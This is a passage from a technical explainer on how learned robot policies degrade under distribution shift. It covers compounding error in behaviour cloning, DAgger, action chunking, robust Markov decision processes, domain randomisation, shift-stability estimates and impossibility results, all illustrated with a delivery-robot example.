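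The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can also be estimated from data. With 100 errors from the new conditions, a standard inequality puts the observed distribution within about 0.14 of the true one at every threshold, with 95% confidence. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction debatable. Collecting more past errors does not reduce the possible loss from a shift of a given size. Estimating the shift requires errors from the new conditions, and an operator with 100 of them can use them to set a new range instead of correcting the old one.

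## How do small errors grow over a sequence of decisions?

The bounds so far assume that a shift comes from outside the policy, but a policy can also cause one. Suppose the delivery robot learned by copying a person who steered it by remote control and always kept it near the middle of the pavement. Even if the streets and weather match the training data, one slightly wrong turn takes the robot closer to the kerb than the person ever steered it. The recordings contain no examples of driving there, so the next decision is more likely to be wrong too, and it may take the robot even closer to the kerb.

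Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert by learning to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation. When one mistake leads to more, researchers call this compounding error.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, limited how much compounding can cost. Suppose an episode has H decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. On the states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the argument has three steps:

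1. Until its first error, the policy does what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state the expert would have reached.
2. The chance that the first error comes at a given step is therefore at most the policy's error rate on the expert's states at that step. Over H steps these rates add up to Hε, which limits the chance of any error in the episode.
3. After an error the policy may be lost for the rest of the episode, which costs at most H.

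Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ εH²

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the bound with a policy that errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers after its first error. That error occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and ruins all H − t + 1 steps from t onward. The table applies this to ε = 0.001.

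| Decisions | Episodes without an error | Average steps lost if each error costs one step | Average steps lost if the policy never recovers | Limit, εH² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 | 368 | vacuous |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 10 | 9,001 | vacuous |

At ten decisions a second, the delivery robot makes 1,000 decisions in less than two minutes. With a 0.1% chance of error at each decision, it would finish only 37% of such stretches without a mistake. How much this matters depends almost entirely on whether the robot can recover. It loses an average of 1 step per stretch if it recovers immediately after each mistake, and 368 if it can't recover.

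The same arithmetic shows how a small change in conditions can cause a steep decline in performance. If the robot errs once in 10,000 decisions on dry pavement and once in 1,000 in the rain, and never recovers, its average loss over 1,000 decisions rises from 48 steps to 368. Calculating the bound requires the error rate for the conditions in which the robot is used, but recordings made on dry pavement only provide the rate for dry pavement. The bound also grows with the square of the horizon, like the return bound for changed dynamics.

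### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

More recordings of good driving may not help, because they mostly cover the same safe positions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing examples with a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
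2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested imitation learning on a racing game in which karts can fall off a track floating in space. Policies trained only on a person's laps kept falling no matter how many laps they were trained on, because the laps were similar and contained no recoveries. DAgger added one lap of data per round. Its policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching obstacles, so the recordings never showed how to get unstuck.

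The guarantee for this approach uses the policy's error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches, again written ε:

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ uHε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares episodes in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Each increase of t by one adds at most u times the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at the new step. Going from t = 0, where the expert controls every step, to t = H, where the policy does, therefore adds at most uHε.

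If the expert can undo any wrong turn at a cost of at most 5, then u is 5, and an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 decisions adds at most 5 to the total cost. If a wheel can get stuck in a drain, u may be close to H, and the bound again grows quadratically with H.

DAgger achieves a low ε only if some policy of the chosen kind can match the expert on all the states collected, and if the training method does nearly as well, averaged over the rounds, as the best single policy chosen afterwards. Ross and colleagues rely on the loss being strongly convex, which is generally not the case for neural networks. Their theorem also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, far more than the 15 that were enough in the kart experiments. DAgger also requires letting a half-trained policy make mistakes, which is harmless in a racing game but could be dangerous beside a busy road.

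### When longer episodes need not cost more

Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the loss really does grow quadratically, but it applies only to a particular learner. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that ordinary behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly after one demonstration. They then prove a stronger result. For any learning method, some environment makes the expected loss at least proportional to

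|S|H² / N

where |S| is the number of states and N is the number of demonstrations. Some states never appear in the data, so the learner has to guess there, and in these environments it cannot repair a wrong guess. The limit holds even if the learner can consult the expert throughout N episodes, so DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case. This is consistent with DAgger's linear bound because u is close to H when mistakes are permanent. The limit no longer holds if the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method for that case whose loss grows more slowly than H².

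Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the horizon drops out altogether. They train with the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Added up over a demonstration, it measures how well the policy predicts the whole sequence of actions. For an expert that does not act randomly, the loss compared with the expert is then at most proportional to

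R × ln(number of candidate policies) / N

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode. A simple case shows why H is missing. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, one of them the expert's own, and 1,000 demonstrations. The learner keeps a candidate that matches every recorded action. A candidate that goes wrong somewhere in more than 1.7% of rollouts has a chance of only about 4 in 100 million of matching all 1,000 demonstrations. With at least 95% confidence, no such candidate among the million survives. The chosen policy therefore errs in at most 1.7% of rollouts, whether they have ten decisions or 10,000. Longer episodes offer more opportunities for error, but longer demonstrations also offer more opportunities to expose a bad candidate.

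The result assumes that the policy uses the same rule at every step. If the policy may follow a different rule at each of 1,000 steps, with a million options for each, there are 10^6000 candidates, and 1,000 demonstrations cannot eliminate the bad ones. The logarithm of the number of candidates then grows in proportion to H. If every step can also earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H. Rajaraman and colleagues allow both, which accounts for their H². With one shared rule, the growth is linear in H if every step can earn a reward, and there is no growth if the total reward is fixed.

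Foster and colleagues tested the last case on a simulated walking robot and an Atari shooting game, with rewards scaled so that the total did not depend on episode length. With the same number of demonstrations, the gap between policy and expert stayed the same on the robot as episodes became longer, and shrank slightly in the game. They also proved that, even with a shared rule, quadratic growth can return when the expert acts randomly and every step earns a reward.

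The condition most likely to fail is that the candidate policies include the expert's. In the kart experiment, the learner was a linear formula applied to images of 25 by 19 pixels. It probably could not reproduce a person's steering, which may be another reason extra laps did not help.

### Why continuous actions are harder

A policy that chooses among four buttons can match the expert exactly, but one that outputs a steering angle will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree. Counting the steering policy's errors is useless because nearly every action is an error. Its performance depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If a deviation grows by 5% per step, one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. If deviations shrink by 5% per step, the total never exceeds 2 centimetres, even when the policy adds a new one-millimetre error at every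 step.

Small errors can grow exponentially even when the environment itself shrinks deviations, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. In the environments they study, deviations die out exponentially fast, both without any control and under the expert's control. Yet in some of these environments, the loss of any simple policy exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. A policy is simple here if its action varies smoothly with the current state, apart from random noise that doesn't depend on the state.

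The proof uses two environments with different experts. Each expert's steering is stable in its own environment but unstable in the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the two environments apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore destabilises at least one environment. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy.

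If the environment itself may be unstable, exponential error growth is unavoidable in the worst case for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, however complex its policy. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't contradict this, because it requires a policy that can reproduce the expert's exact actions with high probability. Simchowitz and colleagues show that no learner can do this in general when the actions are continuous. However, plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. In stable environments, policies that are not smooth, that use memory, or whose randomness varies with the state can also escape the construction used to prove exponential growth.

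### Two remedies

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices can keep errors from growing exponentially. The first is action chunking, usual in VLAs, in which the policy carries out a short batch of predicted actions between observations. Their theorem assumes that deviations die out if the policy does not react to them, so they shrink during a chunk, when the policy cannot react. If the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The theorem also requires the predicted actions to come from a policy that would be stable in some model of the environment, even an inaccurate one.

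Many robot arms meet the first assumption because a fast low-level controller pulls the hand towards each commanded position. On a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues trained policies to predict long sequences of actions and varied how many the arm carried out from each sequence. Success rose sharply when the arm carried out more than one. Predicting a long sequence but carrying out only the first action did not have the same effect. Chunking severely hurt performance on a simulated running robot, which is unstable without constant correction.

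For unstable environments, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to some of the expert's commands before the robot executes them, while recording the commands the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the data show how the expert corrects it. It also pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors would grow fastest. When half the demonstrations have added noise and half do not, the squared deviation grows at most linearly with the horizon for a given error on the data. This does not conflict with the impossibility result, which covers only demonstrations without added noise.

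The method performed about as well as DAgger on the running robot, without executing a half-trained policy. It failed when the noisy commands were recorded instead of the intended ones. The theorem assumes that the expert can recover from the disturbances and that the environment responds smoothly. The second assumption is doubtful when a hand suddenly strikes an object.

### What else chunking does

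Almost every large robot policy now uses chunking, and developers often credit it with reducing compounding error. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunking mainly compensates for a lack of memory. A person who pauses before inserting a table leg remembers how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no record of this and may hover indefinitely. Executing a longer chunk of actions gets the policy past the pause.

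To test this, Zeng and colleagues wrote a program that assembles a table in simulation and acts only on the current and previous states. Policies that copied it did best when they took a new observation after every action. After the researchers added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program, longer chunks of actions worked better again. Policies that copied people also did better with longer chunks on all four simulated tasks.

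Compounding error still had some effect. With only 100 demonstrations from the program without pauses, chunks of four actions worked best, but the advantage disappeared with 200 or more. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections barely changed the best chunk length. These comparisons come from a single task and conflict with Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result, where chunking helped even though the expert used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang's team had too little data, or that discarding the expert's failed attempts made the remaining demonstrations depend on hidden information. They have not tested either explanation on that task.

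If missing memory is the problem, giving the policy more frames should remove the need for long chunks. The table gives success rates from 20 trials per setting on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag.

| Frames the policy receives | Pill: 2 actions per chunk | 4 | 8 | Bag: 2 actions per chunk | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
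| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

On both tasks, chunks of eight actions were best with two frames, and chunks of two actions were best with eight frames. Twenty trials leave wide margins of error (an observed rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%), so the reversal on both tasks is better evidence than the gap between the two best policies.

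Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, used 90 LIBERO tasks to test policies that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old. These policies matched or beat action chunking, even though they made as many separate decisions as an ordinary policy. Chunking therefore does not succeed because it reduces the number of decisions. The human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, perhaps because people take time to react.

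Lazzati and colleagues find that acting on older observations reduces compounding error. In some other settings, a fixed delay did not match chunking, but a delay chosen at random at each step did. They compare this to averaging over several models, since a chunking policy has learned to predict each action from observations of many different ages. These findings do not affect Zhang and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem probably explains less of chunking's practical success than one would expect from its proof alone.

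Chunking also makes a policy slower to react when conditions change midway through a chunk. According to Zeng and colleagues, leading systems can commit to half a second to a second of movement at a time. A delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second could cover 1.5 metres before it reacted to a child stepping into its path.

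## Does training against the worst case make the decline gentler?

The bounds so far take a finished policy and limit how much it can lose. A developer can also prepare for the loss in advance by training a policy for the worst environment it might meet. The standard model for this is the robust Markov decision process. It replaces the single environment with an uncertainty set U, and the goal is to

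choose π to maximise the minimum of J(π, M) over all environments M in U

Training against the worst case resembles a game in which the developer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the environment in U where that policy does worst. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the model to 1973, though most of the research dates from the mid-2000s or later.

### A choice between two routes

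Suppose the delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route earns 10, or loses 100 if the robot crashes, which happens with probability 0.05 in training. The slow route always earns 4. The fast route's average reward is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so ordinary training selects it. For a crash probability p, its average reward is 10 − 110p, which falls below 4 once p exceeds about 0.055.

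| Crash probability on the fast route | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 4.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Slow route | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If U includes every crash probability up to 0.10, the worst case is −1 for the fast route and 4 for the slow one, so a robot trained for the worst case takes the slow route. This removes the decline altogether, but the robot earns 0.5 less per delivery when conditions have not changed.

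The result depends on how wide the developer makes U. If U includes crash probabilities only up to 0.054, the fast route still guarantees 4.06, and robust training picks the same route as ordinary training. The robot then loses 12 per delivery if the crash probability reaches 0.20. Robust training also maximizes only the lowest return within U. It does not reward a gradual decline, and a policy that holds steady across the whole set may fail just beyond it.

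### Planning over many steps

With many decisions, the developer needs the value v(s) of each state, meaning the best worst-case return from there. The robust Bellman equation defines it in terms of the states that can follow:

v(s) = max over actions a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)) ]

U(s, a) contains the permitted next-state probabilities after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The equation evaluates each action under its least favourable probabilities and selects the action with the highest resulting value. To solve it, a computer starts with v = 0 everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, the error is below 0.1 after about 690 passes.

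The equation requires U to be rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, its choices for different actions in the same state are also independent, while in an s-rectangular set they can depend on one another.

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by letting the adversary choose independently in each state, as the policy does. Finding the worst case for a fixed policy then means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary acts and the rewards are negated.

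Without rectangularity, even that step can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément shows this with an environment that gives a reward in only one state. The adversary lowers the return by delaying each visit to that state, under constraints that link the transitions out of different states. It can push the return down to a certain level only if some round trip visits every state exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

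### Why the policies become too cautious

Letting the adversary make each choice separately keeps the problem solvable, but those choices can combine into an environment that can't exist. Suppose the delivery robot must travel along ten streets, each taking one minute when clear and five when dug up. The city has a single repair crew, so at most one street is dug up at a time and the journey never takes more than 14 minutes. A rectangular set ignores this limit and lets the adversary dig up all ten streets, for a worst case of 50 minutes, so the robust policy will choose a 20-minute detour instead.

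What a policy can guarantee also depends on the type of rectangularity. In a version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, a robot repeatedly reaches a junction where exactly one of two lanes is open, and taking the open lane earns a reward of 1. An (s, a)-rectangular adversary can block both lanes, so no policy can guarantee a positive reward. An s-rectangular adversary has to leave one open, so choosing a lane by coin toss each time earns half the maximum on average. If the open lane never changes, a policy with memory can do better, because the first trip reveals which lane to take. The best robust policy may therefore be one that learns about its surroundings instead of assuming the worst case on every trip.

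Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reduce the caution by assuming that the transitions are always a mixture of known patterns, such as how the robot moves on dry and on wet ground, and that only the proportions are uncertain. This excludes next-state probabilities that no mixture could produce. But the proportions can differ for every state and action, so the adversary could still dig up all ten streets. The developer also has to know the patterns in advance.

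### What the guarantee promises outside the set

If the real environment is in U, the policy's return is at least its worst-case value over U. When developers estimate U from data, they can attach a probability to this guarantee. Grand-Clément notes that if U contains the real environment with probability 95%, the guarantee holds with probability at least 95%.

This guarantee, like any over an uncertainty set, applies only within U. Suppose the slow route goes through a park, and in October the city starts locking the gates at dusk. A robot locked in overnight loses 50, while one on the fast route still earns 4.5 on average. The robust choice is then far worse than the ordinary one, and the guarantee doesn't cover this case because the developer included only crash probabilities in U.

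Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, proves a bound that does extend further. Here the developer has samples of some random disturbance, such as gusts of wind, and U contains every distribution within a radius ε of those samples. The gusts that the robot meets in use may come from a different distribution. With high probability,

regret ≤ (2ψ(ε) + d) × Δ / (1 − γ)

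Here d is the distance between the distribution the samples came from and the one encountered in deployment, and ψ(ε) converts the radius ε into the same units as d. Δ is at least the largest single-step cost divided by (1 − γ)².

The bound is very loose for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, the total cost can't exceed 100, but the factor after the brackets is at least a million, so the bound is vacuous unless the sum in brackets is below 0.0001. This factor grows with the cube of the effective horizon, whereas the return bound for changed dynamics grew with the square. The proof also requires costs and movements to vary smoothly. With γ = 0.99, a small difference between two states must not grow by more than about 1% per step.

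The bound also does not show that robust training makes the decline gentler. Widening U increases ψ(ε) and leaves d unchanged, so the limit on regret rises. A wider set gives more confidence that U contains the distribution that generated the samples. Ramani adds that no method can generally bring the error below the distance d without further assumptions.

The method's clearer advantage is a reliable forecast when conditions have not changed. In Ramani's example, a developer plans directly from the samples, without a set around them. The policy's true cost stays within the plan's forecast only half the time for any odd number of samples, and never more than 75% of the time for even numbers. A robust plan with a suitable radius can give a forecast that holds with any chosen level of confidence below 100%.

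### Training on random variations

Robotics developers more often use domain randomisation, which randomly varies simulator settings such as the robot's mass or the floor's friction during training. As *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this maximises the average return over all the variants, not the return in any one of them.

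Domain randomisation and robust training select different routes in this example. If training draws the crash probability evenly from 0 to 0.10, the fast route earns 4.5 on average, so domain randomisation selects it even though it loses money at the top of the range. Robust training over the same range selects the slow route. Domain randomisation would switch only if the training range included enough dangerous conditions to lower the fast route's average below 4.

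*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that randomising the simulator can help when the real robot falls within or near the trained variations, but guarantees nothing for arbitrary conditions. It can also make a policy slow or imprecise on the standard robot, so the text recommends measuring the robot carefully first and randomising only what remains uncertain. Some theorems bound the loss in moving from a randomised simulator to reality. But according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all the known ones require, among other things, a finite number of possible actions, so they don't cover a policy that outputs a continuous steering angle.

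*GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for balancing a pole on a simulated drone. One trained with fixed settings, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with such variations, the randomised policy averaged 643 and the fixed policy 440. The test conditions were inside the randomised policy's training range and almost all outside the fixed policy's, so this is good evidence for randomising. It is weaker evidence about the decline, because the fixed policy scored no worse in the test than in training, where it averaged 428. The randomised policy averaged only 398 in training, which suggests that it had a harder problem to learn.

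Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, tested policies inside and outside their training range. They widened the range of masses for a simulated four-legged robot in stages, and after each stage ran the policy in a target environment. Returns there rose as the range approached the target. The researchers also report that returns fell drastically once the situation looked even slightly less familiar than those in training. Randomisation seems to have widened the range of conditions the policy could handle without making the decline outside that range gentler.

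For a real four-legged robot, Danesh and colleagues widened the range of extra loads in training from ±1 kg to ±3 kg. The robot then carried 3 kg across concrete, carpet and terrazzo without a failure. That load was at the limit of the new range, and the trial didn't include heavier ones. They didn't run the earlier policy with the same load because their check for unfamiliar conditions had rejected it.

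Developers can randomise only what the simulator can represent. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out that changing a simulated robot's settings has the same effect as adding some pattern of forces at its joints. If the simulator has no model of the friction in a particular gear, no setting will produce the right pattern. They instead generate the forces with a small neural network whose weights are randomly redrawn for every episode. Policies trained this way performed better in unfamiliar conditions, both in simulation and on a 100 kg humanoid. The method covers a wider range of changes but still leaves out shifts that nobody listed, such as the locked park.

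### How much shift would it take?

All these methods require the developer to choose a range of conditions in advance. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the problem round. The developer states the worst acceptable average cost, y, and asks for the smallest shift that would reach it. They call the size of this shift the stability:

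I(y) = the smallest KL(Q, P) for which the average cost under Q is at least y

P is the current distribution of costs and Q is the shifted one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln(Q/P), which is 0 when the distributions are the same.

Suppose the delivery company will accept any route that makes money on average. The fast route stops doing so when its crash probability rises from 0.05 to 0.091, a divergence of only 0.014. A hilly route that earns 5.5 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 4.5 has the same average profit of 4.5, but it can tolerate a much larger shift. Its failure probability would have to rise from 0.10 to 0.55 before it stopped making money, a divergence of 0.63.

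Estimating stability from data doesn't require a search through all possible distributions, because it also equals

I(y) = max over λ of [ λy − ln(average of e^(λR)) ]

where R is the cost of one rollout. The developer puts the observed costs into the average, and a computer searches for the best value of the single number λ. The same λ describes the most harmful shift of that size, which multiplies the probability of each cost by a factor proportional to e^(λR) and so makes expensive rollouts more common.

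Large tolerated losses are hard to assess because the answer depends on rollouts that rarely occur. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. If the company tolerates an average of 10, the relevant shift makes losses of around 10 typical, but at present only about one rollout in 22,000 has a loss of 10 or more.

For costs with tails of this kind, Namkoong and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n rollouts, like Hoeffding's margin, when y is at most twice the current average. When y is ten times the average, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/10), and halving it takes about 1,000 times the data instead of four times. No estimator can improve on these rates across all such distributions.

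With too little data, the estimate can also be dangerously optimistic. The robot has a 36% chance of completing 20 deliveries on the fast route without a crash. If it does, the data contain no crash costs for the formula to reweight, so the formula gives an infinite stability, which wrongly implies that no shift could make the route lose money.

Even with unlimited data, the measure covers only losses that were already possible, since the divergence is infinite for any others. Namkoong and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because an unfamiliar situation affects the measure only through its loss, and a long-tailed distribution already gives very high losses some probability. They report that two models predicting people's healthcare use were almost equally accurate on 2015 data, but their accuracy differed sharply in later years. Across their case studies, the designs with the highest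 stability held up well under the shifts they tried.

With stability, the developer does not have to guess the size of the shift before training. But someone still has to judge whether a divergence of 0.014 is likely by October, and the summer's deliveries contain no information about that.

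## Why can no guarantee cover every new situation?

All the guarantees discussed so far need information that the training data cannot supply, such as the size of the shift or which environments belong in the uncertainty set. No method can do without this outside knowledge, because two worlds can look the same during training and later require opposite actions.

### Two worlds with the same training data

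Suppose the city fits its tram crossings with blue lights, which the delivery robot never met in training. In world A, a blue light means that the trams have stopped and the robot should cross. In world B, it means that a tram is coming and the robot should wait. Nothing else differs, so both worlds produce the same training data with the same probabilities. The argument has three steps:

1. Training turns data, and perhaps some random numbers, into a policy. The data have the same probabilities in both worlds, so the trained policy does too.
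2. Let q be the probability that the trained policy crosses at a blue light. It has the same value in both worlds.
3. The policy is wrong with probability 1 − q in world A and q in world B. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

A robot that always crosses is never wrong in world A and always wrong in world B. A robot that tosses a coin is wrong half the time in both, and no method has a better worst case. More deliveries, a larger network or a better learning algorithm would not improve this worst case, because the argument does not depend on any of them. Another ten million deliveries without a blue light might change q, but q would still be the same in both worlds.

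The chance of reading every signal correctly falls as the number of unfamiliar signals grows. If the robot meets ten unfamiliar signals, each with two possible meanings, there are 1,024 possible worlds. Averaged over all of them, any policy misreads five of the ten signals and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reading them all correctly.

Some failures described earlier were of this kind. The hardest letter puzzles contained a symbol that nothing in training explained, and Simchowitz and colleagues' proof about continuous actions used two environments consistent with the same demonstrations.

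The argument no longer applies if the robot has information from elsewhere. For example, a large model's training data may include web pages about tram signals, but then the data differ between the two worlds. The robot would also learn which world it is in if it saw a single tram go through on blue.

The severity of the two mistakes also matters. If the penalty is 1 for waiting wrongly and 100 for crossing wrongly, a robot that always waits loses at most 1 per crossing in either world. When a harmless action exists, taking it limits the damage, but in world A this robot never gets past a blue light.

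### Why milder assumptions do not help

Researchers in domain adaptation usually assume more about the shift. A common assumption is that only the frequency of each situation changes, while the right answer to it stays the same. Another is that at least one rule does well both before and after the shift.

The blue-light example satisfies both conditions. In world A, the right response to a blue light is to cross, and this was already true during training, although no blue light appeared. A rule that is correct on ordinary streets and requires crossing on blue makes no errors before or after the shift. World B also has an error-free rule. The learner can therefore be certain that a perfect rule exists without knowing which of the two it is.

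Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that these two assumptions are not enough in general. Redko and colleagues list this theorem among several impossibility theorems in their survey. It holds even if the learner has unlabelled data from the new conditions. In the example, the learner could have any number of photographs of blue lights, with none labelled with the light's meaning.

This example lacks the closeness between training and new situations that a guarantee needs. The three-term bound on error after a shift also contains D, the largest change, from training to the new situations, in how often two rules disagree. D is large here because a rule that crosses on blue and one that waits never disagree in training but disagree at every blue light afterwards.

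A small D is not enough for a guarantee, though, unless one of the rules under consideration works well in both seasons. Suppose brightness runs from 1 to 1,000, with an odd value for every summer image and an even value for every October image. The rules under consideration call a patch of pavement safe if its brightness is on one side of a threshold. Any two such rules disagree almost equally often in both seasons, so D is at most 0.002. All the summer patches were safe, but the October patches could be all safe or all unsafe. No brightness value changes its label in either case, yet the learner again has to guess. The example is artificial, but it shows that D can be tiny when the rules used to measure it are too simple to separate odd values from even ones.

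### Conditions missing from the training data

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, applies the two-world argument to surroundings that switch between a calm regime and a crisis, as weather and financial markets do. If the training data contain only calm periods, the extra error compared with the best possible rule is, in one of two worlds, at least

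chance of entering the crisis × share of undetermined cases in it × 1/2

A case is undetermined when, as with the blue light, the calm data are consistent with both answers. If tomorrow brings rain with probability 0.3, and 20% of the decisions in rain are undetermined, the robot makes at least 3% more errors in one of the worlds. More dry-weather data cannot lower this figure. The paper's printed theorem gives twice this figure, but that does not follow from the paper's definition of the distance between regimes. The paper is an unrefereed preprint, though this part of the proof is short enough to check by hand.

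The limit weakens once the training data include some crisis periods. If the right answer to an undetermined case never varies, one example is enough to reveal it. If one in 1,000 training deliveries includes a blue light, the chance of seeing none is 37% after 1,000 deliveries and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

The learner needs more examples when the right answer varies. If crossing on blue is right slightly more than half the time in one world and slightly less than half the time in the other, the learner needs many examples to tell which world it is in. For the worst such pair of worlds, Poudel finds that the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Hoeffding's margin does.

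Here n is the number of roughly independent observations, and spells of weather reduce it. Suppose a quarter of days are wet, a dry day turns to rain with probability 0.1, and a wet day turns dry with probability 0.3. Then 1,000 days count as 47 independent blocks under Poudel's method. If wet and dry spells both last ten times as long, the same 1,000 days count as four blocks.

Poudel also tested the theory on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, using five types of model to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day. The change in the models' error had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a penalty based on how much the share of crisis days changed after training. But the change in error was calculated from that same change in the share of crisis days, so the correlation is weaker support for the theory than it looks.

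When the penalty used only training-period data to estimate the future share of crisis days, its correlation with the change in error was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Calm and crisis days were easy to tell apart afterwards, but their future frequency was unknown, and a developer needs that frequency to calculate a value from the formula above.

### What knowledge would be enough?

Two worlds can also differ in what causes what. Suppose one of the delivery robot's streets has a barrier that blocks cars. In training, the barrier was closed on half of all days. The street was crowded on 90% of the days when the barrier was closed and 10% of the days when it was open. The robot knows the barrier's position but cannot see whether the street is crowded until it has chosen a route. It earns 10 for taking the street when it is clear, 0 when it is crowded, and always 4 for taking a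 detour.

Suppose that in world A, closing the barrier draws people into the street, while in world B, the police close the barrier because the street is already crowded. Both worlds fit the training data perfectly, so the data can't tell us whether the street will get more crowded if the council decides to keep the barrier closed every day.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a crowd once the barrier is always closed | 90% | 50% |
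| Average earnings from the street | 1 | 5 |
| Earnings from the detour | 4 | 4 |
| Better route | Detour | Street |

To choose correctly, the robot needs to know the direction of the influence. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that this holds far more generally. The proof describes the environment by a causal model, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

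A shift is then an intervention on the model. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it or reversing it. Interventions can apply to several variables at once. A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows what the shift is and must choose well without further training. Regret here is relative to the best policy for the shifted environment.

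Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about such agents:

- **Theorem 1.** For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an agent's optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal model of everything that influences the reward.
- **Theorem 2.** If the agent's regret is at most δ under each of these shifts, its policies determine the model approximately. For small δ, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing.
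- **Theorem 3.** An approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret, and for small errors the regret grows in proportion to the error in the model.

### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

The proof of Theorem 1 is a procedure for recovering the model by watching where the agent's choice changes. For the barrier, it works like this:

1. Ask which route the robot takes if the council always closes the barrier. The robot has to choose from this description alone, without checking the barrier. Suppose it takes the detour.
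2. Find a fixed situation in which the other route is better. If stewards keep the street clear, the street earns 6 more than the detour.
3. Mix the two, so that a day is of the first kind with probability q and of the second kind otherwise. As q rises from 0 to 1, the better route changes from the street to the detour at a single value of q.
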